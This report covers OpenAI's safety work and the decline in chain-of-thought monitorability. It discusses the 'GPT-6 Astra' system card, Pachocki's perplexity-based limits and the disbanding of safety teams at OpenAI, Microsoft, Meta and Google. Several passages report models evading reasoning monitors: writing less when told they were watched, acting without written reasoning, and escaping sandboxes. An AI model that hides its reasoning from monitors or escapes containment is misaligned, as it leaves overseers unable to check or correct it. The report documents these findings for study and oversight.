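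Exame notes that OpenAI published neither the number of records nor an explanation. The written reasoning may have made the violations look justified, especially to a monitor from the same family of models, which could share the first model's blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective. In other experiments, the reasoning revealed problems that were not visible in the actions, so it is a useful but imperfect safeguard.

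### Why developers may prefer less of it

Readable reasoning uses computing power because the model has to generate every word of it. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found in earlier research that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the strong model uses 10 units of computing per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while the small one uses 2 units per token and needs 8,000 tokens. The small model, the more readable option, then uses 16,000 units to reach the same answer, 60% more than the strong model's 10,000. Leike thought a 10% loss of performance might already be prohibitive for a product.

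Developers can also change how much a model works out before it writes anything. In the usual design, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers for each token. If the stack has 100 layers, a calculation that needs 50,000 steps in sequence takes at least 500 tokens, because the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı* describes an alternative called recurrent depth, in which the model makes several rounds of computation on a query without writing out each one. With ten passes per token, the same calculation could need as few as 50 tokens, and a monitor would have a tenth as much to read.

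A developer might want this design because it lets the model do more reasoning per word it writes. Customers would notice better or faster answers, but few would realize that the company's monitors had less to read.

### From a joint paper to Astra

Safety researchers raised the problem early in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose first authors were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It described readable reasoning as a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for safety. The co-authors included Pachocki and other staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. The paper recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour. A company could follow this recommendation and still choose the opaque design.

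In summer 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research asked for much more, proposing that companies forgo opaque designs. Balesni, who by then worked at OpenAI, followed with a proposal inside the company. Measuring monitorability takes some staff time and computing, but a company that gives up a design could lose its place at the frontier. Asking companies to forgo opaque designs is therefore a much better test of what insiders can get them to adopt.

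OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported that the model's monitorability had declined. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly 30 pages on the subject. One test measures how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models earlier in the year, and none complied more than 15.4% of the time. The company thought this was good news, because a model that can't control its reasoning on request may also be unable to disguise it.

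Astra did much better on this test, which is bad for oversight. For reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, it complied 60.9% of the time, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. GPT-5.6 Sol complied 16.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained actions but no written reasoning. Its monitorability fell further when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

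These tests measured what Astra can do under pressure. They don't show that it hides its reasoning in ordinary work, and it behaved better than Sol in several other evaluations. OpenAI wrote in the system card that a model's underlying alignment is the main protection against harm in a large release, and that monitoring is an additional layer. In *Astra is hard to monitor*, thezvi praised the company's statements but thought they downplayed how much monitorability it had lost.

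OpenAI's position also has a gap, because a company that relies on alignment still has to check whether its model is aligned, and OpenAI did this mainly by reading the model's reasoning. Three days after the launch, Pachocki conceded this in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), calling the ability to check alignment techniques "arguably even more important" than the techniques themselves.

By then the argument had become public. On 4 September the news site Semafor reported that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. A day later, *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Pachocki had warned against a race into unmonitorability. According to *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, leaked details of changes to the model's architecture had briefly made the situation look even worse than it was, and Pachocki hurried to correct misunderstandings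 that might start such a race. If rivals believed that OpenAI had abandoned readable reasoning, they would have less reason to keep their own models' reasoning readable.

Pachocki's essay gave three reasons for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between them and the reasoning developers leave unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no reasoning.

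Pachocki said OpenAI had long tried to protect the method. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users mainly so that the company would never come under pressure to make the text presentable. He hoped researchers could recover some monitorability, partly by training monitors that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring system already uses simple detectors of this kind.

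GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, evaded chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Thezvi wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI didn't seem to have a plan to fix this, though monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had measured monitorability, published the decline and released both models. That counts as a trial in the four steps of adoption, because OpenAI hasn't announced a minimum level of monitorability that a model must reach. It has since dismissed Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang, saying they shared sensitive information with an outside organisation.

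### The November study

On 10 November OpenAI published an investigation into why monitorability had declined. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data. Pachocki was one of the senior authors, and Korbak was also an author, with a note that he had done the work while at OpenAI.

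The researchers used two proxies, measurements that stand in for monitorability itself:

- **No-CoT capability** is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. A model that can work out a difficult plan silently gives a monitor less to read.
- **CoT controllability** is how well a model follows instructions about how to write its reasoning, which is the test that Astra passed 60.9% of the time. A model that can change its reasoning on request may also be able to hide something in it.

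Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' ability to control what their written reasoning contains. The researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

That conclusion depends partly on how well the proxies work. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers cautioned that a model's ability to control its reasoning doesn't prove it intends to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors. The evidence from Astra is more direct because OpenAI measured monitorability itself rather than a proxy, and both sources support the same conclusion.

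The study also suggests that rejecting opaque designs would not be enough to keep models' reasoning readable. It finds that pretraining reduces monitorability too, and pretraining is one of the main ways developers improve models, so a company that rejects those designs would still lose monitorability as its models improve. Rejecting them could slow the loss, which may matter a lot if researchers need another year or two to develop a replacement.

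This account is partly convenient for OpenAI because it attributes much of the problem to general progress, which every developer is pursuing. But the researchers also named architecture as a cause, and they published results that make their employer's newest models look riskier. To measure how much architecture matters, an outside group would need to compare models that differ in architecture but were trained with the same data and computing power, but only a developer can do that at Astra's scale.

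### A limit based on perplexity

Twelve days later, in the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, average their negative natural logarithms, and raise e to that average. Suppose a model gives four correct tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 50% and 25%. The average negative logarithm, called the log-perplexity, is 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A better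 model that gave each correct token 50% would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI published its own figures. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) says they come from a fixed sample of the company's internal code. The last two columns of the table convert them, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
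|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.70 to 0.68 | 2.01 to 1.97 | 50% to 51% |

The numbers change slowly, but OpenAI says important abilities appeared along the way. GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, and GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning. Below 0.8, the company saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki doesn't know what will appear in the next range and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for it. He also expects current methods of auditing alignment to become less effective.

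Pachocki argues for acting soon because he thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that monitoring probably wouldn't improve fast enough to keep up. OpenAI's progress on perplexity accelerated steeply in 2026, though he attributes this mainly to years of research and investment in computing and only partly to automation.

Perplexity has an advantage over tests of particular skills, on which the best models soon reach the top score. Researchers can also follow it during training, so a company could see that it was approaching a limit before the model was finished. But Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports several weaknesses that Pachocki listed. Companies use different training and test data, the measure doesn't correspond to any useful task, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. It also ignores gains made after pretraining,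 including the large gains from written reasoning.

The last weakness is serious. Thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI sold until late 2025. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured it, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data.

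A perplexity limit would also only partly protect readable reasoning. It would restrict improvements in pretraining and probably some opaque architectures, since a model that does more thinking before each token should predict text better. It wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and which the November study linked to models' control over their reasoning. Companies held back on pretraining might put more effort into reinforcement learning. Their models would then depend more on long written reasoning, which is easier to monitor, but might also become better at shaping what they write. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow the limit to address this.

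The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it would start. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is his forecast of where new abilities will appear, not a proposed limit. He suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone that would let developers go further.

### Who responded

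Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while and said he hoped the field could agree on common limits. He linked the essay to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement several developers had signed in September to set standards for safer systems. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thanked Pachocki, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, for leading the effort.

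Suleyman also reported that Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation data. The model scored 0.819, which he placed near the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Thezvi reports that the two scores are directly comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suleyman warned that other companies would need a shared dataset and a measure that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Still, two companies produced comparable figures within days, so the technical obstacle looks manageable.

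A day after OpenAI proposed common limits, Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public reply from other laboratories. Microsoft's response addressed publishing scores but didn't commit the company to stop at any particular score. Ajeya Cotra of METR urged other companies to publish their scores.

Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait. According to thezvi, the quiet period after its stock-market debut lasts until 14 December, and a new disclosure before then could create legal trouble. Anthropic said in its prospectus that Dario Amodei's call to slow frontier AI development doesn't describe the company's own development or release plans. It has also said it prefers to base limits on tests of what models can do.

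### Asking for a joint limit

OpenAI's leaders already say they are persuaded of the danger, unlike in the usual story about insiders, where safety staff understand a danger and executives don't. The company's chief scientist helped write the 2025 paper, and its chief executive endorsed the limits. Even so, OpenAI has asked for a shared limit and hasn't announced one for itself.

The earlier formula shows how this can happen, because the safeguard's cost, C, depends on what rivals do. Suppose C is 12 for OpenAI if it holds back alone, mostly because customers and researchers would leave for competitors, but only 4 if every competitor holds back too. If the company's own benefit, outside pressure and insiders' influence add up to 7, OpenAI will hold back only if its competitors do. If insiders' influence makes up 2 of that 7, doubling it would raise the total to 9, which is still too low for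 OpenAI to adopt the safeguard alone.

OpenAI's case against relying on one company's restraint comes mostly from Pachocki's September essay. He argues that a company has to be at the frontier to influence how AI turns out. He also thinks the world needs powerful, aligned models soon to repair insecure software and defend against other people's AI. He notes that progress on safety has often come from progress on AI itself, as with RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, so a company that fell behind might lose the means to solve the problem. If one company stopped at a limit, its competitors would go on, and their models would be just as hard to monitor.

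The argument about competitors is the strongest, and it resembles Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge in February. The argument about defence is weaker here, because GPT-6 Astra could already find unknown security flaws, so OpenAI could do much of the repair work with its existing models while holding back the next one. Pachocki himself warned against letting defence become an excuse for recklessness. He also wrote that OpenAI would on its own withhold further scaling "as needed".

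OpenAI acted alone when it stopped training for 11 days, kept graders away from the reasoning, and published perplexity scores that help its competitors. Those sacrifices were limited, but a promise to wait for a successor to chain-of-thought monitors has no known end date.

OpenAI would give up much less by making a conditional pledge. It could name a score and promise not to train past it as long as no competitor does. If a rival went further, the promise would lapse, and OpenAI would have lost only the time it took to find out. Rivals would need to publish comparable scores, or auditors would need to check them privately. OpenAI doesn't seem to have made such an offer. Until it does, outsiders can't easily tell whether it would accept a limit if others did, or finds it convenient to ask for one it doesn't expect to get.

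A common limit would stop the leading developer first and give the others time to catch up. If OpenAI has the best base model, its proposal is more credible because the limit would hold it back more than anyone else. If Anthropic is ahead, the limit would mostly slow down OpenAI's competitor. Outsiders can't tell who is ahead because the other major developers haven't published their scores.

Pachocki, OpenAI's most senior researcher, doesn't think voluntary restraint is enough. In September he asked for "widely mandated safety bars", enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies, and said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns in the meantime. Insiders at OpenAI have produced the measurements such a rule might be based on, which outsiders couldn't have done without the company's models. But he and his colleagues haven't secured this safeguard from within, and he is asking for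 outside rules to do so.

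## Safety teams dissolved, merged or restructured

OpenAI's staff could measure how readable its models' reasoning was because the company gave them the time and computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised much more computing power to a single safety effort, and ten months later it broke up that effort's core team. It has since closed or merged several other groups that worked on safety or on its wider mission. Microsoft, Meta and Google have made similar changes. The companies usually explain that safety staff work better alongside the people who build the products. Critics reply that staff spread across other teams have no budget of their own and no senior person whose main job is to object.

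### The Superalignment team

Jan Leike, who then ran alignment research at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, announced the Superalignment team in *Introducing Superalignment* on 5 July 2023. They thought AI systems much smarter than people could arrive within the decade, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback wouldn't work on such systems because it depends on people being able to judge what a model has done.

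Leike and Sutskever had a four-year plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it with vast amounts of computing power. The team first had to learn how to train a model on tasks that people can't easily judge, and hoped to use other AI systems to help with the evaluation. It would then automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would train misaligned models on purpose, to check that its methods caught the worst of them.

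To support this, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date. Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter, and most of the company's earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team published its best-known experiment in December 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether people could one day supervise a system smarter than themselves, so they had a weak model supervise a strong one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older. On language tasks, GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor but fell short of its full ability.

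### What 20% could mean

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (*Fortune*, 2024), Kahn reported that the team never received the computing it had been promised. He spoke to about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with its work, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. One source told him that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

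These readings are far apart, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose OpenAI's computing capacity was 100 units a year in July 2023 and then doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all computing over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |
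| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |

The words "secured to date" fix the amount of computing power as of July 2023, which rules out the first row if OpenAI's capacity grows. Many readers in 2023 probably assumed something like that row, though. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that the project would take a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

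OpenAI could have honoured the last two rows with a small share of its computing, since 14 units would be less than 2% of the total in the fourth year. But the researchers would have had almost nothing to work with for three of the four years they were given to solve the problem.

OpenAI was also vague about who would get the computing. It dedicated the 20% to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so a generous count could include work by groups unconnected to Leike and Sutskever. The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still say that it is keeping the promise. It doesn't seem to have published figures that would let outsiders check.

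A *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026 found that the team received only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*, daily.dev's short summary of the article. In the example, that is 1 or 2 units in the first year, which fits only the last row.

### How the team ran out of computing and leaders

On either reading, the team was struggling to get the computing power it asked for. OpenAI's leaders reviewed computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could request more between reviews. Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down Superalignment's extra requests, even though its total never came close to 20% of the computing capacity the company had in July 2023. Bob McGrew, a vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in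 the decisions. Neither replied to Kahn.

Five of the sources said the shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023. Sutskever, then a board member, had voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and he didn't return to work after Altman came back. The sources said nobody else on the team had enough standing to win arguments about computing. One source disputed part of this, saying the shortage had existed from the start. If so, OpenAI had never budgeted for its promise, and if the shortage began in November, the promise depended on Sutskever's position.

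OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, a day after it launched GPT-4o. Sutskever wrote that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person across most work. Leike resigned the same week and was much more critical. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his statement that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they "reached a breaking point". He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic to continue the same research.

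OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and set out a different approach. They wanted rigorous testing of the models under development, a tight feedback loop, and "harmony of safety and capabilities". That month the company also formed a new safety committee and disclosed that it was training its next frontier model (Morris, 2024).

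In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) thought the best explanation for the team's closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its two leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this because both could have had prestigious, well-paid jobs making models more capable. He allowed that people inside OpenAI might reasonably have come to disagree about the danger, but thought it irresponsible to close the team ten months after calling its work vital.

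Salib's argument is good evidence of what Leike believed, since Leike gave up a strong position to say it, but weaker evidence of the company's motives. Altman and Brockman's reply describes a real disagreement about method, in which one side wanted to prepare for much more powerful systems and the other wanted to test the models it had. A company could hold the second view in good faith. It is harder to see how a company acting in good faith would announce a number and then refuse requests far below it, as this one did.

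OpenAI's executives also deny computing power to people who don't work on safety. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, a press report from February 2026, found that researchers outside language models often had requests denied or received too little to test their ideas. The refusals in 2023 and 2024 may therefore have come from a general preference for the main product. However, OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to the safety team, and had made no such promise to the image and video teams.

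Staff numbers fell after the team closed. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left, from about 30 people to about 16. He was counting from outside the company, and OpenAI didn't give its own figure. It replied that it was proud of its record of providing the safest and most capable systems. Safety work continued, and in March 2025, ten months after disbanding Superalignment, OpenAI published research on catching models that cheat, which later shaped its monitoring.

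### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Five months later, in October 2024, OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for very capable AI. The team's head, Miles Brundage, was leaving the company. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's economic research went to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and that Brundage didn't specify where the rest of the team would go. The effect of the breakup is hard to measure because the team's work was advice, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether anyone else now provides it.

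A month earlier, Altman had announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it early in 2026 and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments and called the change a routine reorganisation (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

How much safety work this ended is debatable. Ropek quoted OpenAI's description of the team as focused on making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Platformer described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is closer to internal communications than to alignment research. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and had left by mid-August.

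### Safety moves under research

In July 2026 OpenAI changed the reporting line for most of its safety staff. Johannes Heidecke, who had run its Safety Systems group since 2024, told colleagues he was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems under her. According to Stan (2026), *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

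Chen's reason, given in the memo, which WIRED saw, was that "the demands on safety continue to increase" because the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. On this view, if a new model arrives every few weeks, a separate team that starts work when the model is finished will always be late, so safety staff have to be involved during training.

But the same fact supports the opposite conclusion, because someone independent might have told Chen that the release cycles were too short. After the merger, if some staff wanted to train faster and others wanted more tests, one executive responsible for both could settle the dispute, and her superiors might never hear about it.

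Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer, its former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy within about a month, as it prepared to go public. One source called this a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. But Sandhini Agarwal also left in July. A year earlier, OpenAI had told the newsletter Obsolete that she was in effect running all of its safety governance work, including decisions about which safeguards a model needed.

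WIRED reported the merger on 10 July, six days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the merger can't have been a response to the public scandal. The incident tested the new structure almost immediately. Axios cited WIRED's description of a messy reorganisation of the alignment teams when OpenAI's models were found to have escaped their sandboxes.

Some of the best evidence for integration comes from the merged organisation's next four months. OpenAI extended its monitoring, moved frontier training offline and built Control Room. In September Jain, who now reported to a research executive, explained publicly why GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't met the bar for release. If integration had silenced OpenAI's safety staff, the company would have been unlikely to cancel a flagship launch 11 weeks later based on their tests. But two incidents in the same period would have strengthened the safety staff's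 case whoever they reported to.

Counting publications wouldn't settle it, because OpenAI lists products alongside research on its safety page.

### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

The Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them. Its leadership changed several times. Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023. The following summer OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. The company called this a bigger role, but Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, judged it much less prominent. The team had another new head by April 2025, and in December OpenAI was advertising the job again. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

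In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among existing groups. OpenAI denied this on 18 August. A spokesperson told several outlets that the team still existed and that its leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

News organisations handled OpenAI's denial differently. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for repeating the report and wrote that the only change was Scandinaro's departure as head of the team. Constantin (2026) added the denial to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* but left the original article in place, and noted that the *Financial Times* hadn't withdrawn its story. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of self-improving AI, according to Adnkronos'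 *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

Both sides describe separate leaders for separate risks, and neither reports that anyone lost a job. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman describing a restructuring that would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". The two sides disagree about whether a group is still a team if it has no head of its own and its specialists answer to the head of safety.

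Constantin wrote that no single team now has a full view of the risks. According to OpenAI, Jain does, but she also runs the rest of safety systems. Considering the risks together matters because one model can now be dangerous in several ways. GPT-6.2 Astra crossed a threshold in all three of Preparedness's areas, and a model that is good at both hacking and AI research is a different problem from two models with one skill each.

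OpenAI continued testing after the reported closure, rating both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Testing time is harder to compare. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety tests from months to days, and Obsolete relayed the company's reply, which referred to its updated framework. In autumn 2026, after both reorganisations, SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its launch. This is only one outside tester and one area of risk, but it doesn't suggest that reviews collapsed.

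Madry returned to OpenAI in October. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), Pachocki had asked him to work on the pace of AI progress and what it should mean for the company's strategy. Madry had left in May to work on AI's economic uses, and he now wrote that safety had to become a central priority. Neither man specified Madry's formal role. OpenAI seems to have missed having someone senior who could think about catastrophic risk across the whole company, though his return could also reflect how much more dangerous the models had become since May.

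### Microsoft, Meta and Google

The cases at other companies mostly involve ethics and responsible-AI staff, who worked more on fairness, harm to users and product design than on the risk of losing control of AI. These cases still show what can happen to a team after a company integrates it.

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022 the company moved most of them into other groups, leaving about seven. It laid off the rest in March 2023, during a larger round of layoffs and while it was rushing to put OpenAI's models into its products. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its AI rules, and said it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work across the company.

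In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and sent most of its members to the division that makes generative AI products. A spokesperson told CNBC that this would bring them closer to the development of core products. Early in 2024 Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which checked projects against the company's AI principles, and moved most of its staff to the trust and safety department. But weeks later Google DeepMind announced a new organisation for AI safety and alignment.

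| Date | Team | What happened to it | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Microsoft, ethics and society | Most staff moved, the rest dismissed | More people elsewhere in the company do this work |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Most staff moved to generative AI products | Brings staff closer to core products |
| January 2024 | Google, Responsible Innovation | Split, with most staff going to trust and safety | Strengthens and extends the work |
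| May 2024 | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 25 people reassigned | Closer links between safety and capabilities |
| October 2024 | OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Economic research moved, others redeployed | None reported |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Seven people reassigned | Routine reorganisation |
| July 2026 | OpenAI, Safety Systems | Put under a vice-president of research and safety | Faster training and shorter release cycles |
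| July 2026 | OpenAI, Preparedness | Disputed | Team still exists; deeper integration |

### Integration or independence

OpenAI also breaks up teams that have nothing to do with safety. Ryan reports in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* that in November 2026 the company dismantled its robotics team and moved the staff into research and product groups, saying this would speed up progress. That makes it less likely that the company was targeting safety. But unlike a robotics engineer, who still shares the research division's goals after joining it, a safety reviewer sometimes has to pursue different ones.

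Integrating safety staff into other teams has advantages. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah described how a safeguard can fail because it disrupts colleagues' work, and staff who sit with those colleagues find out sooner. OpenAI put Control Room in the software that every research job uses, which would have been difficult for a team with no standing among the engineers who maintain that software. Integrated staff also don't need to win a separate computing budget. OpenAI's monitoring gets roughly 20% extra computing because the work isn't allowed to run without monitoring, while Superalignment's computing depended on a promise to the team.

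Independence is most clearly useful when a safety team has to object to a decision. A separate team can put its objection in writing to the board, and its head can resign publicly if executives ignore it, as Leike did. Outsiders can also notice if the team shrinks. Once a company has spread the staff across other groups, it can describe all of them as working on safety, and outsiders can't tell how much time they spend on it. Microsoft's case shows that integration can also leave behind a small team that is easy to cut.

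Superalignment, however, couldn't get the chips it needed even though it was a separate team. It had a co-founder in charge, a famous name and a publicly promised share of the company's computing. Kahn's readers learned about the shortfall only because people leaked it. A separate team gives outsiders something to check only if the company also publishes how much computing the team receives.

The two arguments are partly about different jobs. People who build monitors, train models to be honest or design sandboxes probably belong with the researchers whose systems they change. People who decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release have more reason to be separate. Banks divide the work in a similar way. Traders manage risk day to day, and a risk department that doesn't report to them sets the limits. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group provides some of this separation, but its members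 still work for the executives they advise.

Outside assessors could provide more of the independence that internal safety teams lack. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that assessors from METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI during a pilot, though METR said the company redacted some of what METR could share.

A company that integrates its safety staff into other teams could still let people check on them by publishing two numbers each quarter, using a fixed definition: how many employees spend most of their time on safety, and how much computing they used. If OpenAI had done this from July 2023, the dispute over what its 20% computing pledge meant would have ended about three months later, when the first figures came out.

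## Resignations and dismissals of safety researchers

Jan Leike couldn't get his team the computing power OpenAI had promised, and he made the shortage public when he resigned in May 2024. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Managers listen more carefully to a critic who could easily leave, but the people who care most about an organisation's standards are often the first to go, which leaves fewer critics inside.

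Hirschman also saw that exit means something different when an organisation's decisions affect everyone. A driver can simply stop buying a bad make of car, but a safety researcher who leaves an AI developer still has to live with whatever the company builds, and so has a reason to keep arguing from outside. He noticed that officials who disagree with a dangerous policy often stay because they believe that the worse things get, the more the government needs somebody sensible inside. Buck Shlegeris makes a similar argument when he advises safety staff against leaving companies that employ very few of them.

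### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI once asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company or mention the agreement, according to a May 2024 report by Kelsey Piper in Vox. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes him as saying he had lost confidence that the company would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement so that he could criticise OpenAI later, and expected to lose equity that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

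Sam Altman apologised soon after Piper's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the terms and told former employees that it wouldn't enforce their promises of silence unless those promises bound both sides.

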